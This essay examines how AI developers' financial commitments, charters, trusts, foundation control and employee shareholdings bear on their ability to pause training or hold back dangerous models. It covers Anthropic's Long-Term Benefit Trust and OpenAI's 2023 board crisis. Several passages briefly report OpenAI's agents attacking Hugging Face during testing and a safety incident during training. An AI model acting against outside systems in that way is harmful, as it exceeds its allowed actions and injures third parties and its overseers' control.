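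This advantage would shrink over time. Anthropic has ordered its future chips on the assumption that better models will attract far more customers. After a year or two without a new model, it might have more capacity than its customers needed, especially if competitors had continued training.

Withdrawing a model may cost a developer more than a few months of sales, because many customers have no long-term contract and could leave. The Los Angeles Times reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If withdrawing one model drove all five away for good, Anthropic would lose roughly $17 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. It has enough cash to cover that loss for years, but the loss would continue after the model returned.

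Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Hindustan Times reports that it restored them in early July after reworking their safeguards. Customers could use its other models in the meantime, and its revenue still rose by 47% in the next quarter, so the withdrawal evidently didn't ruin it. The episode is only weak evidence that Anthropic would withdraw models on its own initiative, because the American government had ordered it to restrict access to its most advanced models that summer.

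### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has less revenue than Anthropic to support commitments of a similar size. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion in September, when the comparable figure for Anthropic was $517 billion. OpenAI's total includes an October 2025 promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and a contract with Oracle that press reports put at about $300 billion. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, $750 billion is nearly nineteen years of sales, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is about thirteen years of its own sales. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in length and conditions.

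OpenAI would also run out of money sooner if its sales stopped. Its operating costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter. Even if it still had all of the $137 billion it raised in 2026, that money would last about twenty months without revenue, and less once computing payments rose.

OpenAI has lowered its computing plans at least once. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, down from an earlier figure of $1.4 trillion over a longer period. Much of the larger sum was probably a goal rather than a binding commitment.

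OpenAI has also renegotiated contracts. In 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, and Nvidia replaced its offer of money for each new data centre with an ordinary investment. These changes show that large partners will reopen a deal when it suits both sides. But there is no public sign that a supplier has cut OpenAI's minimum payments, or that OpenAI has asked for a cut because of a safety decision.

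### Whether a developer can reduce the bill

A developer that pauses training can use its chips for safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or monitoring what they do. OpenAI did some of this during the September 2026 pause, when it set teams of agents to look for flaws in its own systems. But the developer still has to pay for the chips, and safety research doesn't bring in revenue to cover the cost.

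A developer can raise money by reselling computing capacity. SpaceX's AI arm, which develops models that compete with Claude, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion. A developer with spare chips can evidently find a customer while computing is scarce. But SpaceX didn't do this for safety reasons, and its customer was another frontier developer. If a developer paused because it thought training had become too dangerous, then rented its chips to a rival that kept training, it would recover its money but might not make anyone safer.

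Resale would work worst if many developers slowed down together, as Amodei has said they should, because they would all have chips to spare at the same time and the price would fall. Anthropic would have an additional problem because many of its chips are Google's specialised TPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, since fewer customers can use them.

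Deferring payments may be easier. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year. If the minimum applied only to the ten-year total, Anthropic could spend nothing for six months and still meet it by spending about $11.6 billion a year afterwards. Annual minimums would prevent this. Slower growth could also delay financing from Amazon, which has promised up to $15 billion in three parts as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. No supplier has publicly agreed to defer a developer's payments because of a safety pause.

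The developer has much more bargaining power before it signs. It could ask for the right to suspend payments during a safety pause, resell capacity, or cancel at short notice. But Anthropic buys capacity twelve to eighteen months ahead, before anyone can test the models that will run on it. According to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon that computing capacity was the company's biggest business dilemma, and he has warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances.

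Buying too little long-term capacity can also be expensive. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes Anthropic's return to an operating loss in the third quarter to the short-term capacity it bought. A developer can give up short-term capacity more easily in a pause, but if it relied on that capacity for most of its computing, it would have less cash when the pause came.

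## Trusts, foundations and public benefit law

A developer that can afford to pause still needs someone who has the authority to order a pause and no strong reason to avoid one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to arrange this. Both are public benefit corporations with a separate body that chooses most or all of the directors, a charitable foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

### What the law asks of directors

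Delaware courts rarely question how the directors of an ordinary corporation pursue its long-term value. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the result and acted in good faith. If shareholders sue a board for delaying a model by six months, the board can argue that the delay will spare the company other lawsuits and lost customers, and it will nearly always win.

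The board is in a weaker position if it openly gives up shareholders' money for the public's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two controlling owners of the classified-advertising site craigslist had tried to protect its community-minded business practices from eBay, a minority shareholder. A Delaware court struck down one of their defences because directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy that they admit isn't meant to benefit shareholders financially.

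Harm to outsiders also counts only to the extent that it affects the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, because most Meta shareholders also own other companies. Laster, the judge in the Trados case, dismissed the claim.

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, which creates the balancing duty for public benefit corporations, lets their directors consider harm to outsiders for its own sake. The company's charter must also name a public benefit. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

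Suppose a company would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model now rather than in six months. The directors estimate a 5% chance that the early release will cause $100 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay a tenth. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected share is only $0.5 billion. An ordinary board that wants to wait has to argue that the release would cost the company more than this, perhaps because a disaster would ruin its reputation. The board of a public benefit corporation can justify waiting on the grounds that $5 billion of harm outweighs $2 billion of profit. But it could also release the model, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest must get.

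Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore made it far easier to sue. A safety charity could now buy enough shares to challenge a reckless release, and a hedge fund could buy enough to challenge an expensive delay. Courts would apply the same lenient test to both challenges. Someone harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws.

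The legal form probably matters most when another company makes a takeover bid. Once the directors of an ordinary corporation decide to sell control, they generally have to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation can turn down the highest bidder because that bidder would weaken the safeguards.

Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation give up that status by an ordinary majority vote of shareholders, once the board has proposed the change, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. Axios suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares of a public benefit corporation, which could make it slightly harder for the company to raise cash.

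### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Directors who are free to put safety first may still not want to, so it matters who chooses them. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. The trust's power to choose directors grew in steps, and it now elects four of the seven. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

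The trust works through one of five share classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes based on the 2026 prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
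| T | The trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company run by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |

The general votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The trust fills its own four seats, but thezvi notes that it needs a nominating committee's consent for one of them. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Stock-exchange rules would normally require the committee to have independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

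Anthropic told investors that this structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, but parts of it have precedents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares it with the New York Times, where a family trust controls a class of shares that elects about 70% of the company's board. Like Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders have votes out of proportion to their shares, but no single founder controls those votes.

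Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its Class F share, so four of them can outvote the chief executive. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A shareholders, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to investors, whom the structure normally keeps out. For example, if three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour, then 70% of the Class F share's votes also count in favour and the proposal passes.

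A founder can also lose this vote by leaving the company, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This keeps absent founders from running the company, but a founder who resigned in protest at an unsafe release could also no longer help direct the 50.1%.

If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition out of founder control begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, and Class A shareholders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an outsider who won one year's election would gain only some of the seats. This is unlikely to happen soon, because five of the seven founders would first have to stop being eligible members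 without being replaced.

### Who can override the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who had worked on the trust, describes a "failsafe" in the original design that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

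*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 reading of the charter then in force, describes two ways to change the trust's terms. One required approval from holders of 85% of the general votes. The other required the consent of several groups, including holders of 75% of most of the voting preferred shares. Both also required approval from 75% of the board. On a five-member board with three directors elected by the trust, that meant four votes, so weakening the trust would have needed support from at least two of the directors it had elected.

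thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the 2026 share classes let the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' part of this power comes from Class E shares, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares the employees have pledged to charity. The Class E shares expire when the founders' Class F share does.

If thezvi is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors towards the people who run Anthropic. That protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits, but much less from founders and staff who want to go ahead with something dangerous. Employees who have given away more of their shares get more votes, which should favour people who care about the mission. But donated shares are worth more when the share price rises, so someone who wants to fund malaria treatment with Anthropic shares could have a sincere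 moral reason to prefer an early release.

### A disagreement over a release

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. The trustees can advise the board and ask the four directors they elected to stop the release, but they can't order a delay or dismiss the chief executive themselves. If all four directors agree, the board votes 4–3 to hold the model back, and management has to comply or risk dismissal. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because it doesn't count in elections for the trust's seats.

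However, the four directors owe their duties to the company and can reach their own view. If one of them sides with the founders, the vote goes 4–3 in the founders' favor. The trust could remove that director, but if the seat is the one that needs the nominating committee's consent, the committee could delay the replacement. That would leave the board tied 3–3, so a motion to stop the release would fail and the model would go out on Monday.

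The founders could also try to change the trust's powers with the employees' help. That would probably take too long to settle an argument about one release. But trustees who know the founders can eventually overrule them may oppose them only in extreme cases.

In the reverse case, where the founders want to hold a model back but the trustees think it's safe enough, the managers don't release it. To overrule them, a majority of directors would have to order the release and probably replace the chief executive, and the trustees wouldn't personally gain anything by forcing it. A halt is therefore much more secure when the founders want it than when only the trust does.

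A lot still depends on the founders' own judgement and motives. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of them had more than 240 million Class A shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. That is still an enormous amount of money, but an extra billion probably matters less to someone who already has four. While they ran it, Anthropic has also given up some revenue by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by choosing not to develop image and video generators.

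If Anthropic ran short of cash, it could sell new shares without diluting the Class F share's 50.1%. The founders could therefore finance a long pause without losing control, which most founders can't do. But new investors might refuse to invest unless Anthropic weakened the trust, and the people able to change it would then have to choose between the trust's powers and the money. If Anthropic became insolvent, its creditors would take priority, and a court could approve the sale of its models to a company with no such trust.

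### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI first tried to limit the influence of money in 2019 by capping investors' returns, which changed the risks those investors had reason to take.

Suppose an investor can choose between a careful plan that is certain to return 50 times the investment and a reckless one with a 20% chance of returning 1,000 times and an 80% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap on returns, the reckless plan is worth 200 times the investment on average, so the investor prefers it. If returns are capped at 100 times the investment, the reckless plan is worth only 20 times on average, so the investor prefers the careful one.

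The caps did very little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure. An investor hoping to make ten times its money had the same reason as any other shareholder to want the next model released on time. The caps may also have loosened over time. According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had arranged for them to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times the investment into one of more than 600 times within ten years.

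Altman wrote in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition would indeed make any one company less likely to earn enough to reach its caps. But if the caps were unlikely to matter, investors had little reason to object to them. Some may have disliked the complexity, but others presumably saw a real chance of very large profits. SoftBank cared enough to make half of its $40 billion investment conditional on the change.

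### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has relied more on its nonprofit's control than on the caps. Under the old structure, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. The OpenAI Foundation now appoints and can remove all of the company's directors, so it has more control over OpenAI's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. New share sales reduce the Foundation's stake but not its right to choose the board.

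The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the tests in OpenAI's safety framework. It can do this without first replacing any directors, while Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California made these powers a condition of allowing the restructuring. Kolter, as chair, must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who weren't also directors of the company. OpenAI must also give Delaware notice before significantly changing its governance.

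The promise that OpenAI's directors will consider only the mission on safety and security questions goes well beyond public benefit law. In the earlier example, section 365 would let a board give the $2 billion of profit more weight than the $5 billion of harm. OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to count the $2 billion at all. They could still release the model if they honestly believed that doing so served humanity, and they might argue that a particular delay was a commercial question rather than a safety one. But the promise is the closest thing in either company's structure to a duty to give up profit to prevent harm, and public officials can go to court to enforce it.

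Those officials need to know that something is wrong before they can act. Neither office runs a laboratory that could test a frontier model, so both rely heavily on what they learn from OpenAI, whistleblowers and the press.

It is also hard to tell whether the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the committee ordered either decision. The managers may have acted because they expected the committee to stop them, or the committee may have played no part.

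The committee's clearest power is over releases, which come after training is over. That power doesn't fully address incidents that happen earlier, such as the Hugging Face attack during testing and the September incident during training. The committee also oversees OpenAI's safety practices generally and can demand safeguards, so it might be able to demand a pause in training too.

The Foundation could do little to help if a halt left OpenAI short of cash, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. The two funding rounds of 2026 would have diluted its original stake of about 26% to roughly 22%, ignoring any other new shares. At the November valuation, that stake would be worth about $275 billion. OpenAI's operating losses exceed $40 billion a year. The Foundation could sell shares to cover them, but it would be selling after the halt had frightened investors.

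This wealth also gives the Foundation a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust doesn't have. If holding back a model lowered OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $27 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, and the rule about the mission is supposed to stop them from considering the loss when they make safety decisions. But they might find the loss hard to ignore, especially if they thought the danger was small.

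### Whether the overseers would act

Defenders of these structures argue that they give managers room to accept short-term losses. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that supporters of founder control make the same argument, saying that leaders who can't be voted out don't have to chase each quarter's share price. Many index funds and governance specialists dislike supervoting shares because shareholders can't remove a founder who is doing a bad job. Their objection also matters for safety, since a founder with that much control can ignore investors whether they demand speed or caution.

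Some evidence comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control several large companies. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. This fits the defenders' argument, although founders who choose this kind of ownership may have been more patient to begin with.

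Foundations sometimes use their power over a board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but more than three-quarters of the votes. In October 2025, the chairman and all the other independent directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which had wanted faster and deeper changes to the board as the company lost ground to competitors. So a foundation with a minority of the shares can replace a board quickly, though this one did so for largely commercial reasons.

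Ben & Jerry's is a less encouraging precedent. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would oversee the social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever disagreed and in 2022 sold the Israeli business to a local licensee over the board's objections. The board sued, but a judge declined to block the arrangement. Because Unilever ran the business, it could act first and leave the board to seek a remedy afterwards. An AI developer's managers can also act first, and a court cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them.

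Critics of Anthropic's trust doubt that it would even try to stop a release. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and complains that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no concern about existential risk. A milder criticism comes from thezvi, who describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

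Specialists in AI safety wouldn't necessarily make better trustees. Someone like Bernanke, who has run a powerful institution in a crisis, may be more willing to stand up to a chief executive than a researcher whose friends work at the company. The trustees could get the expertise they lack from advisers. A bigger problem is that most of what they know about a new model comes from Anthropic. The company's safety framework has provided for them to see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and to be consulted on changes to the framework, but employees write those reports. Trustees can ask hard questions about the tests in a report, but they will probably never hear about tests that nobody ran. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to bring into the company could help, if they can speak to the trustees without going through management.

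The trust is not publicly known to have overruled Anthropic's managers. For example, it didn't publicly oppose the decision in February 2026 to drop the unconditional pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little, or they may have objected in private and lost. A body can also have influence without using its formal powers, if managers drop plans they know it would reject, but outsiders can't distinguish such a body from one that approves everything.

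Anthropic has its own reasons to keep the trust's powers moderate. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME. That answer probably made it easier for Anthropic to raise money. It reassured investors because the trustees can't suddenly remove a chief executive they no longer trust, but the same limit might not reassure someone worried about safety.

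The most general criticism is that financial incentives will eventually prevail. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this "amoral drift" in a 2017 article about companies with ethical shareholders. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it operates carefully and $110 if it doesn't, and most of its thousands of shareholders would vote for care. A buyer who plans to drop the safeguards offers $105 a share. Each shareholder knows that one small sale won't decide the outcome, so each takes the extra $5. The buyer gains control and ends the careful policy, even though most of the shareholders wanted to keep it.

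Anthropic's share classes block this kind of takeover. Someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. At OpenAI, a buyer would have to deal with the Foundation.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review, argued that structures like these still leave a developer exposed to pressure from the people and companies it depends on, whether or not they have votes. A developer can't train a frontier model without skilled researchers and huge amounts of computing power. If enough researchers threaten to leave, or a cloud company can hire them and carry on the work, the directors may have to give way whatever the charter says.

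Skilled staff can also push a developer toward safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to set up a company with more emphasis on safety, and some researchers would probably resign if either developer became reckless. Large cash reserves help too, because a developer that can pay its staff and suppliers through a long pause is harder to threaten. The drift argument is strongest when employees' savings depend on the next share sale, because the people a board most needs to keep then have a direct financial interest in its decision.

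## Employees' shares and the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees were a few weeks away from selling some of their shares when the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but within five days it agreed to take him back, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### How staff turn shares into cash

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares. In 2023 OpenAI issued units, which were claims on its profits that worked much like shares for employees.

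Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, but they can sell them in a tender offer, where investors agree to buy shares at a fixed price, up to a set total and before a set date. In OpenAI's 2023 offer, a group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock at a valuation of $86 billion, Best of AI reports. The company's valuation had been about $28 billion that April. OpenAI issued no new equity in the offer, HRKatha explains, so the money would go to the sellers, not the company.

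If the price of a unit rose in step with the valuation, an employee whose units were worth $1 million in April now had about $3 million. If she plans to sell a third of them and a dispute over safety makes the buyers cut their price by a fifth, she receives $800,000 instead of $1 million, and the units she keeps fall from $2 million to $1.6 million. If the buyers withdraw, she gets no cash. She therefore has a strong reason to want the dispute to end quickly, even if she cares about safety.

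Staff can also leave together, a power that no charter lists. A company can replace one researcher. If most of its researchers resign in the same week, it still owns its models and chip contracts but has few people who can improve or run the models. Its shares then lose most of their value, so employees who expect their colleagues to leave have less reason to stay. plawiuk (2023) reposted a Bloomberg article that attributed the OpenAI staff's leverage to their rare skills.

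### Five days in November

Altman was one of six directors. On Friday 17 November, four of the others dismissed him: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly that he hadn't been candid with the board. They briefed Microsoft shortly after telling Altman but didn't notify the other investors, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three senior researchers resigned that day.

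By Saturday the tender offer was in doubt. According to The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell their shares told The Information that they now expected either no sale or a lower price.

On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours before the stock market opened on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Shontell (2023) wrote that morning in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the share sale was "as good as dead" unless Altman returned to OpenAI.

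Staff were already signing a letter that demanded the board's resignation and Altman's return. They wrote that they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had "assured us that there are positions for all" of them (quoted in Personnel Today). By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

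The board's legal position was still strong, since its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to Fortune (2023), a lawyer warned Toner that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her duties if she didn't resign immediately. Toner replied that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission" of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

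Her reply was legally defensible, but letting OpenAI collapse would probably have done little for the mission. The same researchers would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders. The board couldn't have kept the research under nonprofit control by refusing to give way.

On the night of 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The old board won some concessions: Altman didn't immediately get his seat back, and he accepted an independent investigation. The tender offer went ahead at the original $86 billion valuation, and employees had until 5 January to decide whether to sell.

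### Why nearly everyone signed

Some employees later said that money was a large part of why they threatened to leave. One told Business Insider that Altman wasn't the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff", which is plausible because leaving would have destroyed the equity that staff wanted to protect. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and staff doubted it would match their equity, according to Best of AI.

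The number of signatures is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on the Friday, also signed. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competitor and Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility. But she and Sutskever both had serious complaints about Altman and still asked for him back.

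Some employees may also have signed out of fear. In a 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and feared what he might do if he returned. Wccftech reports that some staff felt pressure to sign. Because 97% of the company signed, employees who didn't would have been easy to notice.

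The board also gave staff very little reason to take its side. The signers complained that it had provided no evidence for its allegations, according to PYMNTS, and Shear himself said that its handling of the dismissal had "seriously damaged our trust". Toner said the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. That justifies saying nothing before Friday, but not saying so little over the weekend. Six months later she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Some employees might have refused to sign if they had heard this on the first day.

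Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. Without it, staff would have had to find jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money and obtain chips for a new company. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune (2023)), but Microsoft could take the whole team at once and already supplied OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also had a lot to lose if OpenAI collapsed, because it used OpenAI's models in its own products. Nadella signalled that he wouldn't oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

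Venture investors may have been more directly involved in the revolt. Shontell understood that one venture firm had helped to draft the staff letter, though she didn't name the firm or her source.

These explanations are hard to separate because all of them favored Altman's return that weekend. Money probably explains much of why employees acted so quickly and unanimously, since even those who distrusted Altman stood to lose money if he left. But a board that depended less on Microsoft, or explained itself better, might have withstood the same financial pressure.

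### A dismissal that wasn't officially about safety

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the events for OpenAI's new board. According to the board's chair, Bret Taylor, the firm concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner and McCauley have pointed out that OpenAI has not published the full report, but their own accounts mostly agree with the firm's conclusion. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner, in testimony played at the 2026 trial, described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act.

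The board wasn't trying to stop OpenAI from selling its models, either. Shear said he wouldn't have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*.

The episode is strong evidence that a board can have an undisputed legal power and still be unable to use it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a board held back a dangerous model. Staff with shares to sell would again have money at stake. But a delay of a few months would threaten the value of their shares much less than losing the chief executive and most of the researchers, and a board that could point to a failed safety test could make a far better case to them.

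### Share sales since 2023

Employee share sales have grown much larger. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* and 凤凰网's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) describe the largest.

| Date | Developer | Amount | Valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2024 | OpenAI | Up to $1 billion | $86 billion | Thrive Capital and others |
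| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and others |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $5 billion to $6 billion planned | About $350 billion | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself |

Developers use these sales partly to keep their staff. Meta had offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and reporter.gr's *OpenAI* describes the October 2025 sale as a way for OpenAI to resist such offers. A developer that cancelled a sale during a safety crisis might therefore lose the people it needed to fix the problem.

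A completed sale has nearly the opposite effect from a pending one. An employee who has just received $1 million for their shares can better afford a fall in the share price, or to resign on principle. But if the company holds a sale every year, staff will soon be waiting for the next one. Many also choose to keep their shares. In July 2026, trades in Anthropic's shares implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, yet almost no holders would sell (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Anthropic was also considering letting existing holders sell in its listing, which gave them another reason to wait (The Information, *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*).

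Unlike the earlier sales, OpenAI's 2026 buyback had no outside investor who could withdraw, as Thrive might have done in 2023. OpenAI paid the March price even though its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and it had interrupted some training, so staff who sold lost nothing because of the interruption. But the buyback used OpenAI's own cash, which left it with less money to cover future losses. The amount equalled about two months of operating losses at its third-quarter rate.

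Pledging shares to charity also reduces an employee's personal stake in the share price. If the price falls 10%, an employee with $10 million of shares loses $1 million. If she has pledged 80% of them, she loses $200,000 and the charity loses $800,000. She may still want a high price for the charity's sake.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

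*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made that day, with 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Most of them probably owned shares in their employers. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed despite owning stakes worth billions of dollars. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and OpenAI was about to complete its buyback. That so many employees signed a letter that could eventually lead to slower growth suggests that equity alone does not determine what they want.

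The signers were still a small minority. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, using LinkedIn to count employees, that they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are far below the 97% of 2023, but the comparison is a little unfair because the count came within a day of publication and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

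Signing also carried fairly little risk. A slowdown that binds every developer costs a shareholder much less than one that binds only her employer, because no rival can take the customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers were not revolting against management and didn't threaten to resign.

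Some signers commented on what was driving the hurry. Toby Scales of Google Cloud warned against letting AI be shaped "solely by the demands of capital markets". Far more blamed competition between companies or countries. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These comments come from people who chose to sign, but who work inside the developers, and they support the view that competition would push developers to hurry even if investors did not.

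In another staff letter in 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on work that Anthropic had refused to do under looser limits. The signers were asking their employers to risk losing a customer to competitors, which could cost shareholders more than an industry-wide slowdown.

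## Selling shares to the public

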